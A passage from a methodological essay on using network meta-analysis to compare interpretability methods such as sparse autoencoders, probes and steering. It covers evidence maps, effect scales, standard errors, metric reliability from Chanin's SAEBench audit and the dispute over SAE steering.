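AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues both have an arm called PCA, but AxBench uses a single direction found without labels, while Kantamneni and colleagues train a logistic regression on several such directions, so the two arms need separate nodes. SAEs also come in several architectures, and Karvonen and colleagues mainly set out to compare seven of them. If architecture is part of the setup, those comparisons fall inside the SAE nodes and add no links. Their study does add a link between using one latent and using several.

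On that reading, the four studies cover 17 methods. AxBench compares twelve of them with one another, which gives 66 links. Kantamneni and colleagues compare six, which gives 15 more if the reviewer can recover a separate score for each classifier. One further link joins the single latent to the classifier on several latents. So 82 of the 136 possible pairs have direct evidence and 54 have none. For example, none of the studies compares difference-in-means with a classifier on several latents, although a practitioner might well be choosing between the two. The reviewer can only infer that comparison, most simply through the linear probe, the one method that AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues share.

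Of the 82 links, 81 each rest on a single study. The link between one latent and several has more than one, but their evidence overlaps because Chanin reran the SAEBench tests. The newer of the two probing tests in Chanin's audit is also based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Counting all of these as independent would overstate the evidence.

The formula gives 82 − 17 + 1 = 66 independent loops. Of these, 55 lie inside AxBench and ten inside the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and results within a single study agree automatically. Only one loop crosses studies. It runs from the linear probe to the single latent (AxBench), then to several latents (Karvonen and colleagues), and back to the probe (Kantamneni and colleagues). The network therefore allows only one test of whether direct and indirect evidence agree, and the studies in that loop used different models and metrics.

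A full extraction would add a few comparisons to the map. Karvonen and colleagues also report non-SAE baselines for some of their tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried other numbers of latents in side experiments.

The steering network depends even more on one study. AxBench again has twelve arms and 66 links, though one arm, full fine-tuning, covered only 20 concepts on the smaller model. Arad and colleagues add no links, because all five of their own arms are versions of SAE steering without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen copied their LoRA score from AxBench, but they ran prompting themselves alongside both kinds of SAE steering. One set of runs used latents that they had matched to topics from eleven Stack Exchange forums, and the other used 100 random latents with their automatic descriptions. Each set compares SAE steering fairly with prompting, because prompting had the same concepts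 and instructions. The two sets used different concepts, so they don't directly compare the two kinds of SAE steering. Two links therefore have a second study, and the other 64 rest on AxBench alone.

### How medical networks compare

*Characteristics of Networks of Interventions* (Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues, 2014) collected 186 medical networks published through 2012, each with at least four treatments. The median network had 21 studies and six treatments, whereas the detection map has four studies and 17 methods.

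Medical networks get their links from many studies that each compare a few treatments. In the 68 networks with loops for which Nikolakopoulou and colleagues had outcome data, the medians per network were 19 two-arm trials and two three-arm trials, and only about a quarter of the networks contained a four-arm trial. Interpretability has a few studies that each compare many methods. Twelve methods tested in one experiment share a setup, but a mistake with one of them, such as poor tuning, affects its links to the other eleven, and there is no other study to reveal it.

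In 35 of the 186 networks (19%), every treatment had been compared only with a common comparator, usually a placebo. These star-shaped networks have no loops, but they had a median of three studies per link, compared with two in the other networks.

At two studies per link, medical networks are not rich in data. Medical reviewers also do not always use the loops they have to check whether direct and indirect evidence agree. Of the 151 networks with loops, 32% came with an appropriate statistical check and 44% reported no check of any kind. These figures are old, and the share with no check was already falling by 2012. They may also make medical networks look denser than they were, because Nikolakopoulou and colleagues included only networks with more trials than treatments. That rule would have excluded the detection map.

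### What happened when pruning researchers tried this

More papers would not necessarily solve the problem. Blalock and colleagues collected the results reported in 81 papers, two classics from the early 1990s and 79 published since 2010, to find out which pruning technique gives the best trade-off between a network's accuracy and its size or speed. Because many papers gave only changes from an unstated starting point, they rescaled all the results as if each method had started from the same model. They then plotted accuracy against size or speed, but did not fit an NMA.

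They could confirm that pruning often shrinks a network a great deal with little loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat removing parameters at random, at least when pruning removes many parameters. But they concluded that they could not answer their main question from the literature.

One reason was that too few of the methods had been compared with each other. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Nearly all made three comparisons or fewer, and dozens of the modern methods had never been compared with anything in a later study.

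The papers also used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, in 195 combinations. The most popular combination appeared in only 22 of the 81 papers. Even papers that shared a popular combination used different metrics and reported results at different degrees of pruning, often just one. The plotted results had no standard deviations, so Blalock and colleagues often could not tell whether a small lead was meaningful. Differences in the starting model, data preparation, training schedule and software library could also have affected the scores.

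One of those differences was in fine-tuning, the further training that researchers usually give a pruned network to recover its accuracy. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) later found that papers used very different learning rates for this step, and that a rate of 0.01 worked much better than the 0.001 common in older work. With a better fine-tuning schedule, they got a basic 2017 method, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, to reach 75.24% accuracy on a standard image task with the network running 2.31 times as fast. Two 2021 methods had reported 75.16% and 75.36% at the same speed.

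Wang and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison must hold the starting model and the fine-tuning constant, so that any advantage comes from the pruning. The field's most popular way of comparing methods did not ensure this. Their result leaves open whether the newer methods are better, because they compared their retuned baseline with other papers' published scores, and some of those methods might also improve with a better schedule.

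## Turning benchmark scores into comparable effects

Once every arm is in the table, the reviewer can turn the scores into effects. Each effect needs two arms from the same study, a scale, and a standard error. It also needs a metric that measures the right thing, which some popular interpretability metrics don't do.

### Why effects come from within a study

Chanin's audit of SAEBench shows how subtracting scores from different setups can mislead. When the probe used five latents, one SAE scored 0.852 on the benchmark's original probing test, which has five datasets, and 0.800 on the newer test, which has 113. If one paper had reported the first score for method A and another paper the second score for method B, A would appear to lead by 0.052, although A and B are the same SAE. A fixed correction for the difference between the tests would not help, because with a single latent the SAE scored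 lower on the original test (0.722) than on the newer one (0.763).

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the problem to two students who sit different years' exams. A student who scores 60% may have had easier questions than one who scores 50%. If both sit the same exam, its difficulty mostly cancels out when we compare their scores. Some effect remains because a hard test can also stretch or shrink the gap between two methods, by an amount that depends on the scale used to measure the gap.

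### Four scales for an effect

Suppose method A classifies 80% of texts correctly and method B 85%.

| Scale | Formula | Effect of B against A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | $p_B - p_A$ | 0.05 |
| Log odds ratio | $\ln\dfrac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)}$ | 0.35 |
| Standardized mean difference | $(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)/s$ | Depends on the standard deviation $s$ |
| Share of the gap closed | $(x_B - x_A)/(c - x_A)$ | 0.25 if the ceiling $c$ is 1 |

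A method's odds of success are its success rate divided by its failure rate, which gives 4 for A and 5.67 for B. The ratio of B's odds to A's is 1.42, and the log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of that, 0.35.

The raw difference is the easiest to understand, but it treats all five-point gains alike. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 0.94 to 0.99 removes five sixths of them. Studies with tasks of different difficulty may therefore disagree on this scale only because some tasks left more room for improvement.

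The log odds ratio allows for this, giving 0.20 for the first rise and 1.84 for the second. The reviewer can also convert it back into accuracy for any baseline. An odds ratio of 1.42 would lift a baseline of 0.60 to 0.68, but a baseline of 0.95 only to 0.964. However, the log odds ratio requires counts of successes and failures, which an AUROC or a steering rating from 0 to 2 does not provide. It is also unstable near a perfect score. With 1,000 texts, getting 999 right instead of 998 gives a log odds ratio of 0.69, twice the effect in the table, though with a huge standard error.

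A subtler problem is that averaging accuracy over datasets can change the odds ratio. For example, B might raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.667 on one dataset and from 0.90 to 0.947 on another, an odds ratio of 2 on each. The average accuracy then rises from 0.70 to 0.807, an odds ratio of only 1.79. The reviewer should calculate the log odds ratio for each dataset and then average them, but many papers report only the overall accuracy.

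The standardized mean difference puts scores with different units on one scale by dividing by a standard deviation, $s$. In medicine this is normally the standard deviation among patients. A benchmark has several standard deviations to choose from, and the effect depends so heavily on the choice that this scale is probably a last resort. The five-point lead is 0.13 standard deviations if $s$ is the spread of right and wrong answers among texts, 0.5 if $s$ is a spread of 0.10 among datasets, and about 17 if $s$ is the 0.003 that Chanin found among repeated runs of the original probing test with five latents. Even if every study uses the spread among datasets, a study with more varied datasets will have a larger $s$ and so a smaller effect for the same lead.

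The share of the gap closed is the actual gain divided by the possible gain. One SAEBench metric, spurious correlation removal (SCR), is calculated this way. The benchmark trains a probe to recognise a profession from texts in which profession always coincides with gender, so the probe may learn gender instead. It then removes the latents most associated with gender. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between this probe and one trained on unbiased texts that the removal closes.

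If the gap between baseline and ceiling is small, this scale magnifies noise. With a baseline of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.96, a chance gain of 0.005 closes half the gap. The result also depends on which method is the baseline. If moving from A to B closes 25% of the gap, moving from B to A widens it by 33%, but an NMA needs the two effects to be equal in size and opposite in sign. The remedy is to score every arm relative to the same floor and ceiling before subtracting, as MIB does for circuits.

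Choosing the floor then takes as much care as choosing the ceiling. In one of Chanin's tests, a trained SAE had a probing accuracy of 0.858, and an SAE with random weights and a similar number of active latents reached 0.744. The trained SAE has covered 72% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score if the floor is guessing, at 0.5, but 45% if the floor is the random SAE.

Wang suggests combining different evaluations of two language models by their z-scores (the difference between the models divided by its standard error). This can show whether one model reliably beats another, but a z-score can't serve as an effect in an NMA because it doubles when the test set grows fourfold, even if the difference between the methods stays the same.

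For the concept-detection network, the log odds ratio seems the best main scale when studies report counts for each dataset, with the raw difference as a check. For AUROC or steering ratings, the raw difference is simpler, as long as all the studies use the same metric.

### What the standard error should count

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the simplest case, in which the only uncertainty comes from the choice of test examples. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ texts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 texts, that is 0.0126 for method A and 0.0113 for method B. For the difference,

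$$SE_{B-A} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' results on the same texts. If A and B used different texts, $r$ is zero and the standard error is 0.017. If they used the same texts and tended to fail on the same ones, with $r = 0.5$, it falls to 0.012. Papers rarely report $r$, so a reviewer without the individual results has to estimate it or accept the larger error.

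Both figures assume that the texts are independent. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. AxBench has a similar structure, because its 5,000 responses for each method come from only 500 concepts.

Datasets can also be the unit of analysis. Suppose B leads A by an average of five points over five datasets of 1,000 texts each, and the lead varies among the datasets with a standard deviation of six points. The standard error is about half a point if the reviewer treats all 5,000 texts as independent, but $6/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.7 points, if the reviewer treats each dataset as one observation. With the larger standard error, B's lead is no longer clearly different from zero. More texts per dataset would hardly reduce this error, but with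 113 datasets and the same variation it would be about 0.6 points.

The right figure depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. An NMA of interpretability methods is nearly always about the wider population, because people need probes that work beyond those five datasets.

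Random seeds add two more units, which are easy to confuse. An evaluation seed changes only the scoring, such as which texts train a probe or which words a steered model generates, while a training seed produces a new SAE. Wang points out that rerunning an evaluation on the same questions measures only the noise in the answers, not the variation due to which questions were chosen. The usual error formulas don't fit training seeds. When Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed, one benchmark produced more significant differences than expected by chance, and another produced fewer.

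If a language model grades the outputs, as in AxBench, the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt also affect the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in two applications.

The last unit is the model under study. Most interpretability papers use only one or two models, which is too few to estimate how much an effect varies among them, so an NMA has to include that variation in its random-effects term. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, treat the number of benchmarks and the number of repetitions as competing uses of a limited budget, and note that a study of how well a method generalises may need more benchmarks. For an NMA, adding a second language model would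 often be more useful than adding a tenth evaluation seed.

### Arms that share a baseline

A study that compares methods X and Y with the same baseline supplies two effects, but not two independent ones. If the baseline happens to score two points too low, both methods look two points too good. In general,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X-B,\,Y-B) = \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,B) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,B).$$

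If all three scores have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the covariance between the two effects is $v(1-r)$. Each effect has variance $2v(1-r)$, so their correlation is 0.5 whatever $r$ is. The correlation is higher if the baseline score is noisier than the other two.

Ignoring this causes larger errors as the number of arms grows. AxBench has twelve arms for steering, so a reviewer could calculate eleven effects against one of them. Under the same assumptions, treating the eleven as independent would make the standard error of their average about 2.4 times too small. It would also make the standard error of X against Y too large, by a factor of 1.4, because the baseline's error cancels in that comparison but the analysis would count it twice. A reviewer can avoid both problems by entering a study with $k$ arms as $k-1$ effects together with their covariances. NMA software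 can do this, but it requires the variance of the baseline arm, which papers that report only differences leave out.

### Five runs of the same SAE

All this assumes that the metric is worth analysing, which Chanin tested for six SAEBench metrics. To measure each metric's evaluation noise, Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times. It was a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

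| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Probing, five datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
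| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

RAVEL tests whether a method can edit one fact about a city without changing the others. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'.

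The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, can mislead when the mean is near zero. TPP's coefficient is 39% with 10 latents removed and 2.8% with 500, but its standard deviation is 0.010 in both cases. An effect is a difference between scores, so the standard deviation is the appropriate measure.

The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that is significant at the 5% level. Chanin calculates it as $t \cdot s\sqrt{2}$, or about $3.9s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ is 2.78 because $s$ comes from only five runs. Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin gives $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five, but the accompanying formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$, which are safer.

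### Can the metrics tell SAEs apart?

A metric with little evaluation noise may still fail to distinguish SAE designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which progressively larger groups of latents, starting with the first few, must each reconstruct the activations on their own. The variants differed in how many of these groups each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, scored it repeatedly during training, and split the variation in each metric into differences between variants, seeds and successive snapshots.

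Only seven of 34 scores had a clear signal, with more than 20% of their variation due to the variant. In simulations of pure noise, a share that high occurred less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores describe the reconstruction or how many latents are in use. The other three are the 113-dataset probing test with one latent, the same test with five, and the RAVEL "disentangle" score. Twelve more scores showed weak evidence of a signal, and 15 showed none.

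Varying the evaluation seed is no substitute for varying the training seed. On the original probing test with one latent, evaluation noise was modest, but 71% of the variation among these SAEs came from the training seed and only 5% from the variant. If a paper trained each variant only once, the differences it reported on this test would mostly be due to chance in training.

On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won with each of the three training seeds. But Chanin notes that three random picks from four variants would all differ 38% of the time, so the count adds no independent evidence. Three seeds are also few for estimating how much each source contributes to the variation, so the percentages for each source are rough.

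The metrics did better on a second group of four SAEs with larger differences in design. Their rankings of those SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. But these are also the SAEs whose TPP and SCR scores fell during training. TPP scores fell for all four whenever the metric removed 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell for two even at the standard setting of ten.

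### Do the metrics track known features?

The artificial activations in Chanin's audit come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and are built from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a space of only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions.

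Two scores compare an SAE trained on these activations with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score measures whether each latent is active at the same times as its matching feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with five seeds per setting, and for most designs the spread among seeds was too small to see on their plots. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes, which had the advantage of labels and a tuned threshold for each feature.

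Their results also cast doubt on reconstruction, the most stable kind of metric in Chanin's audit. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction despite their poor latents. When the researchers made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved even though its latents matched the true features less closely.

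For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and ranked them by each benchmark metric and by their MCC. The table gives the correlation between each metric's ranking and the MCC ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Metric | Few latents (1 for probing, 10 for others) | More (4 or 100) | Most (16 or 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, features the SAE should learn | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
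| TPP, features the SAE should learn | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the SAE has no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing does reasonably well, but its scores bunch near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP at its standard setting of ten latents has no relation to MCC, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. With 500 latents it correlates better with MCC, but the correlation is even stronger for features the SAE was too small to learn, where there should be none. SCR looks acceptable at ten latents, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents it tends to rank the better SAEs last. Across variations of the artificial data, its correlation at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but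 these figures are very uncertain because each variation had only five trained SAEs.

Chanin couldn't test RAVEL or the automatic descriptions this way, because the artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words. For a second check, which covered all six metrics, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but pointed in the wrong direction. Both probing tests and the automatic descriptions scored nearly the same as before. Scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL fell sharply, so these metrics do detect gross damage. This is another reason to keep detection and steering in separate networks.

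The artificial data are limited because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that features are straight directions, which may not hold for every concept in a real model, and had to guess how many features there are and how much those features overlap. But TPP and SCR also declined during training on Gemma-2-2B, so the case against them doesn't depend on artificial data alone.

### Why pooling can't repair a bad metric

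A meta-analysis reduces random error, but it leaves a shared bias untouched. Write the effect in study $i$ as

$$Y_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the true difference in quality, $b$ is the error that the metric introduces every time, and $e_i$ is chance. Suppose one SAE design is truly better by 0.03, but the metric shifts the comparison by −0.08. A single study with a standard error of 0.05 would on average report −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.05, which still includes the truth. Pooling 25 such studies narrows the interval to between −0.07 and −0.03. The analysis is now confident that the better design is worse.

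If a metric gives the worse method a higher score, converting the scores to a log odds ratio or a standardized difference keeps the wrong sign. The usual checks for disagreement among studies won't reveal the error either, because studies with the same bias agree with each other. The reviewer has to exclude such metrics in the protocol, before seeing which methods score well on them. On present evidence, that means leaving out TPP and SCR, and not using reconstruction as a measure of how good the latents are.

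### When a paper reports no spread

Many papers report only one score for each method. The best remedy is to look for released results or code. With results for each text, the reviewer can calculate a paired standard error. Results for each dataset are nearly as useful, because the reviewer can take the difference between two methods on each dataset and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of datasets.

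If the paper gives only accuracies and the number of texts, Miller's first formula gives the standard error of each arm. Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, so one can stand in for the other. In the earlier example this rule would give 0.0126, against 0.0120 from the full formula. Wang's data come only from tests scored right or wrong, and the rule is unreliable near guessing level. It also leaves out variation among datasets, training seeds and models, so the result is a minimum.

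For a bounded score, the reviewer can calculate the largest possible standard error from the mean and the sample size. Ratings between 0 and 2 with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(2-m)}$. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, AxBench reports means of 0.580 for LoRA and 0.140 for SAE steering, over 500 concepts. The standard errors across concepts are therefore at most 0.041 and 0.023, and the standard error of the difference is at most their sum, 0.064. LoRA's lead of 0.44 is about seven times that, so the choice of concepts can't explain it, although the choice of model or grader still might.

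A reviewer can also borrow a standard deviation from a similar study. Chanin's figures are available for SAEBench, but they varied by up to a factor of about two among four SAEs and include only evaluation noise. The reviewer should not treat a missing standard error as zero, because that would give the study infinite weight. If the reviewer has to guess, the guess should be on the large side, and the reviewer should repeat the analysis without the study to see whether the conclusion changes.

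## Checking whether studies are similar enough to link

An indirect comparison combines results from studies that may have used different models, data and tuning. Some of these features change the size or direction of an effect, and those that do are called effect modifiers. Transitivity requires that studies of different comparisons have similar effect modifiers. Software will calculate an indirect estimate even if they don't, so the reviewer has to check this first.

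### How an indirect comparison goes wrong

The steering results in *AxBench* can show what happens when linked studies are not similar enough. One of the methods it tests is LoReFT, a relative of LoRA that learns small edits to a model's activations instead of added weights. Suppose one laboratory compared prompting with LoRA only on the small model, Gemma-2-2B, and another compared prompting with LoReFT only on the larger Gemma-2-9B. With *AxBench*'s average ratings, the first would find prompting ahead of LoRA by 0.076, and the second would find it ahead of LoReFT by 0.303. Subtracting the first difference from the second suggests that LoRA beats LoReFT by about 0.23.

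The indirect estimate is wrong for both models. *AxBench* compared the two methods directly, and LoReFT scored higher at every layer tested, by an average of 0.07 on the small model and 0.18 on the large one. The indirect estimate fails because prompting's score rises from 0.71 on the small model to 1.07 on the large one, while the scores of the two fine-tuning methods barely change.

Write $d_{XY}(s)$ for the lead of method X over method Y in setup $s$. With A for prompting, B for LoRA and C for LoReFT, the indirect estimate of B's lead over C is

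$$d_{AC}(\text{large}) - d_{AB}(\text{small}) = d_{BC}(\text{large}) + \left[d_{AB}(\text{large}) - d_{AB}(\text{small})\right].$$

The term in brackets is the bias. It is zero if model size doesn't change A's lead over B. Here it is 0.41, which turns a true difference of −0.18 into an apparent 0.23.

Many differences between studies are harmless. A harder test that lowers every method's score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between methods. Even an effect modifier causes no systematic bias if it is balanced across comparisons. If both laboratories had tested both models equally often, the bias would have cancelled, and the estimate would have described the average effect across the two model sizes.

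### A checklist for interpretability

The table lists seven features that a reviewer should record for every study. The scores in the last column come from *AxBench*.

| Feature | What to record | How it can change an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, size, instruction tuning | Prompting leads LoReFT by 0.00 on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.30 on Gemma-2-9B |
| Layer | Where the method reads or edits activations | On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means leads SAE latents at steering by 0.13 at layer 20 and by 0.02 at layer 31 |
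| Data | Texts, concepts, instructions, and how researchers chose them | Some concepts may have a good SAE latent and others none |
| Ablation type | Whether researchers replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt | A circuit may cope with one replacement and fail with another |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions | A judge that expects the concept by name may favour prompting |
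| Labels | How many, and which arms used them | Choosing latents with labels lifts SAE detection from an AUROC of 0.695 to 0.917, but steering goes from 0.165 to 0.157 |
| Tuning budget | Settings tried, and data used to choose among them | A longer search helps a method that has a strength to set, but not one without |

The reviewer then makes a second table with a column for each comparison, because transitivity depends on whether the comparisons differ from each other. Here it is for part of the steering network. Where a semicolon separates two entries in a cell, the first is for *AxBench* and the second is for Jørgensen and Hansen.

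| | Prompting v LoRA | Prompting v SAE latent chosen by description | Prompting v SAE latent chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | *AxBench* | Both | Both |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B; 9B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B; 9B |
| Layers on 9B | 20, 31 | 20, 31; 17, 32 | 20, 31; 17, 32 |
| Concepts | 500 automatic descriptions | The same 500; 100 random descriptions | The same 500; the forum tags that best matched a latent |
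| Steering step | None | Adds a direction; fixes the latent's value | Adds a direction; fixes the latent's value |
| Strengths tried | None | 14; 20 | 14; 20 |

Each row shows where the comparisons differ. The difference in concepts looks like the most serious problem, since only the last column includes concepts that researchers chose because they matched a latent.

With this few studies, a reviewer can't test statistically which study features are effect modifiers. Medicine has the same problem. The usual advice is to have at least ten studies before relating effects to study features, but Ades and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 15,000 Cochrane reviews in which three quarters of the meta-analyses had seven or fewer. In interpretability, however, a benchmark can vary the model or layer within a single study, as *AxBench* did, and a reviewer can use those results to decide which features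 are effect modifiers before looking at the rest of the literature.

### The dispute over SAE steering

*AxBench* and the study by Jørgensen and Hansen used the same benchmark procedure but reached very different conclusions about SAE steering. In both studies, a language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

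In *AxBench*, the average ratings over both models were 0.894 for prompting, 0.615 for LoRA, 0.239 for difference-in-means and 0.165 for SAE latents. The concepts were descriptions that language models wrote for the latents of public SAEs. *AxBench* acknowledges that these descriptions often capture particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE result.

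Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity in a post predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA reference (about 0.6). SAE latents had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on the same model in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better than the SAEs.

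The comparison with LoRA is weak because the copied LoRA score is for the *AxBench* concepts. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on the automatic descriptions, and LoRA might have too. An NMA can use only the comparison with prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen show the SAE results only in figures, but they released every generated response with its ratings, so a reviewer could calculate the averages.

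Several changes of setup seem unable to explain the improvement:

- **Steering strength.** Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each latent and wrote that *AxBench* had used one value for all of them. But according to *AxBench*, its researchers chose the strength separately for every concept. The studies differ in the amount of tuning, since one used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths and the other used 15 instructions at a time to choose among 20.
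- **Steering step.** Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the latent at a set value, a technique called clamping. *AxBench* tried this as well, and it did worse than adding a direction (0.088 against 0.165).
- **Sparsity.** Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with only about ten latents active at once, but less sparse SAEs gave similar results.

They also steered with 100 random latents, using the automatic descriptions, and considered the result largely consistent with *AxBench*. This suggests that the choice of latents and labels was the main cause. In another test, the latents their procedure selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their automatic descriptions, so the new labels can't be the whole explanation.

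However, *AxBench* had also tried choosing latents with labelled data, and steering did not improve. If a reviewer gives SAE steering with labels its own node, it should include both this arm and the SAEs of Jørgensen and Hansen. The node would still combine two very different results, because prompting leads by 0.91 on Gemma-2-9B in *AxBench* and by far less in the later study.

The most likely reason is that the two studies searched in opposite directions. *AxBench* started from a given concept and took the latent that detected it best, even if it steered poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen started from all possible pairs of concepts and latents and kept the best matches, so they tested only concepts that the SAE represents well. Their minimum of 50 posts also favoured popular topics. They therefore changed both part of the method (how to choose a latent) and part of the setup (how to choose the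 concepts).

The two results therefore apply to different questions. The *AxBench* result is relevant to someone who wants a model to mention a particular topic, since they can't swap that topic for another that happens to have a good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is more useful for finding out whether well-matched latents control what their labels describe. A pooled average would not answer either question. Jørgensen and Hansen's result may also depend on the model, because they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

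### Scores for automatic descriptions

Many papers compare SAEs by scoring how well automatic descriptions of their latents predict the latents' activity on new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on the scoring procedure. It used SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 latents per experiment.

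The comparison covered four metrics. In simulation, a language model uses a latent's description to predict how active the latent is on each word. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked words are responsible for the activation. Purity measures whether the latent is strongly active only when the described concept is present.

To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

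$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same latent's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means each latent keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement. Each cell lists the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

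| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

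Apart from fuzzing, the metrics are mostly robust to rewording, but drawing new examples from the same texts almost completely changes how the latents rank. A low ICC between text collections is partly expected, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less convincing.

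van der Ben and colleagues then compared these sources of variation with the SAE's architecture. The four procedural choices together accounted for more variation than architecture on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. The gaps between architectures were also inconsistent. Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

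This is a strong argument against comparing one SAE's score from one paper with another SAE's score from a second. Its implications for an NMA are less clear, because an NMA uses differences within studies. If a change of texts raises the scores of two architectures equally, the change isn't an effect modifier. Average scores were also much steadier than the scores of individual latents. Across the four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688.

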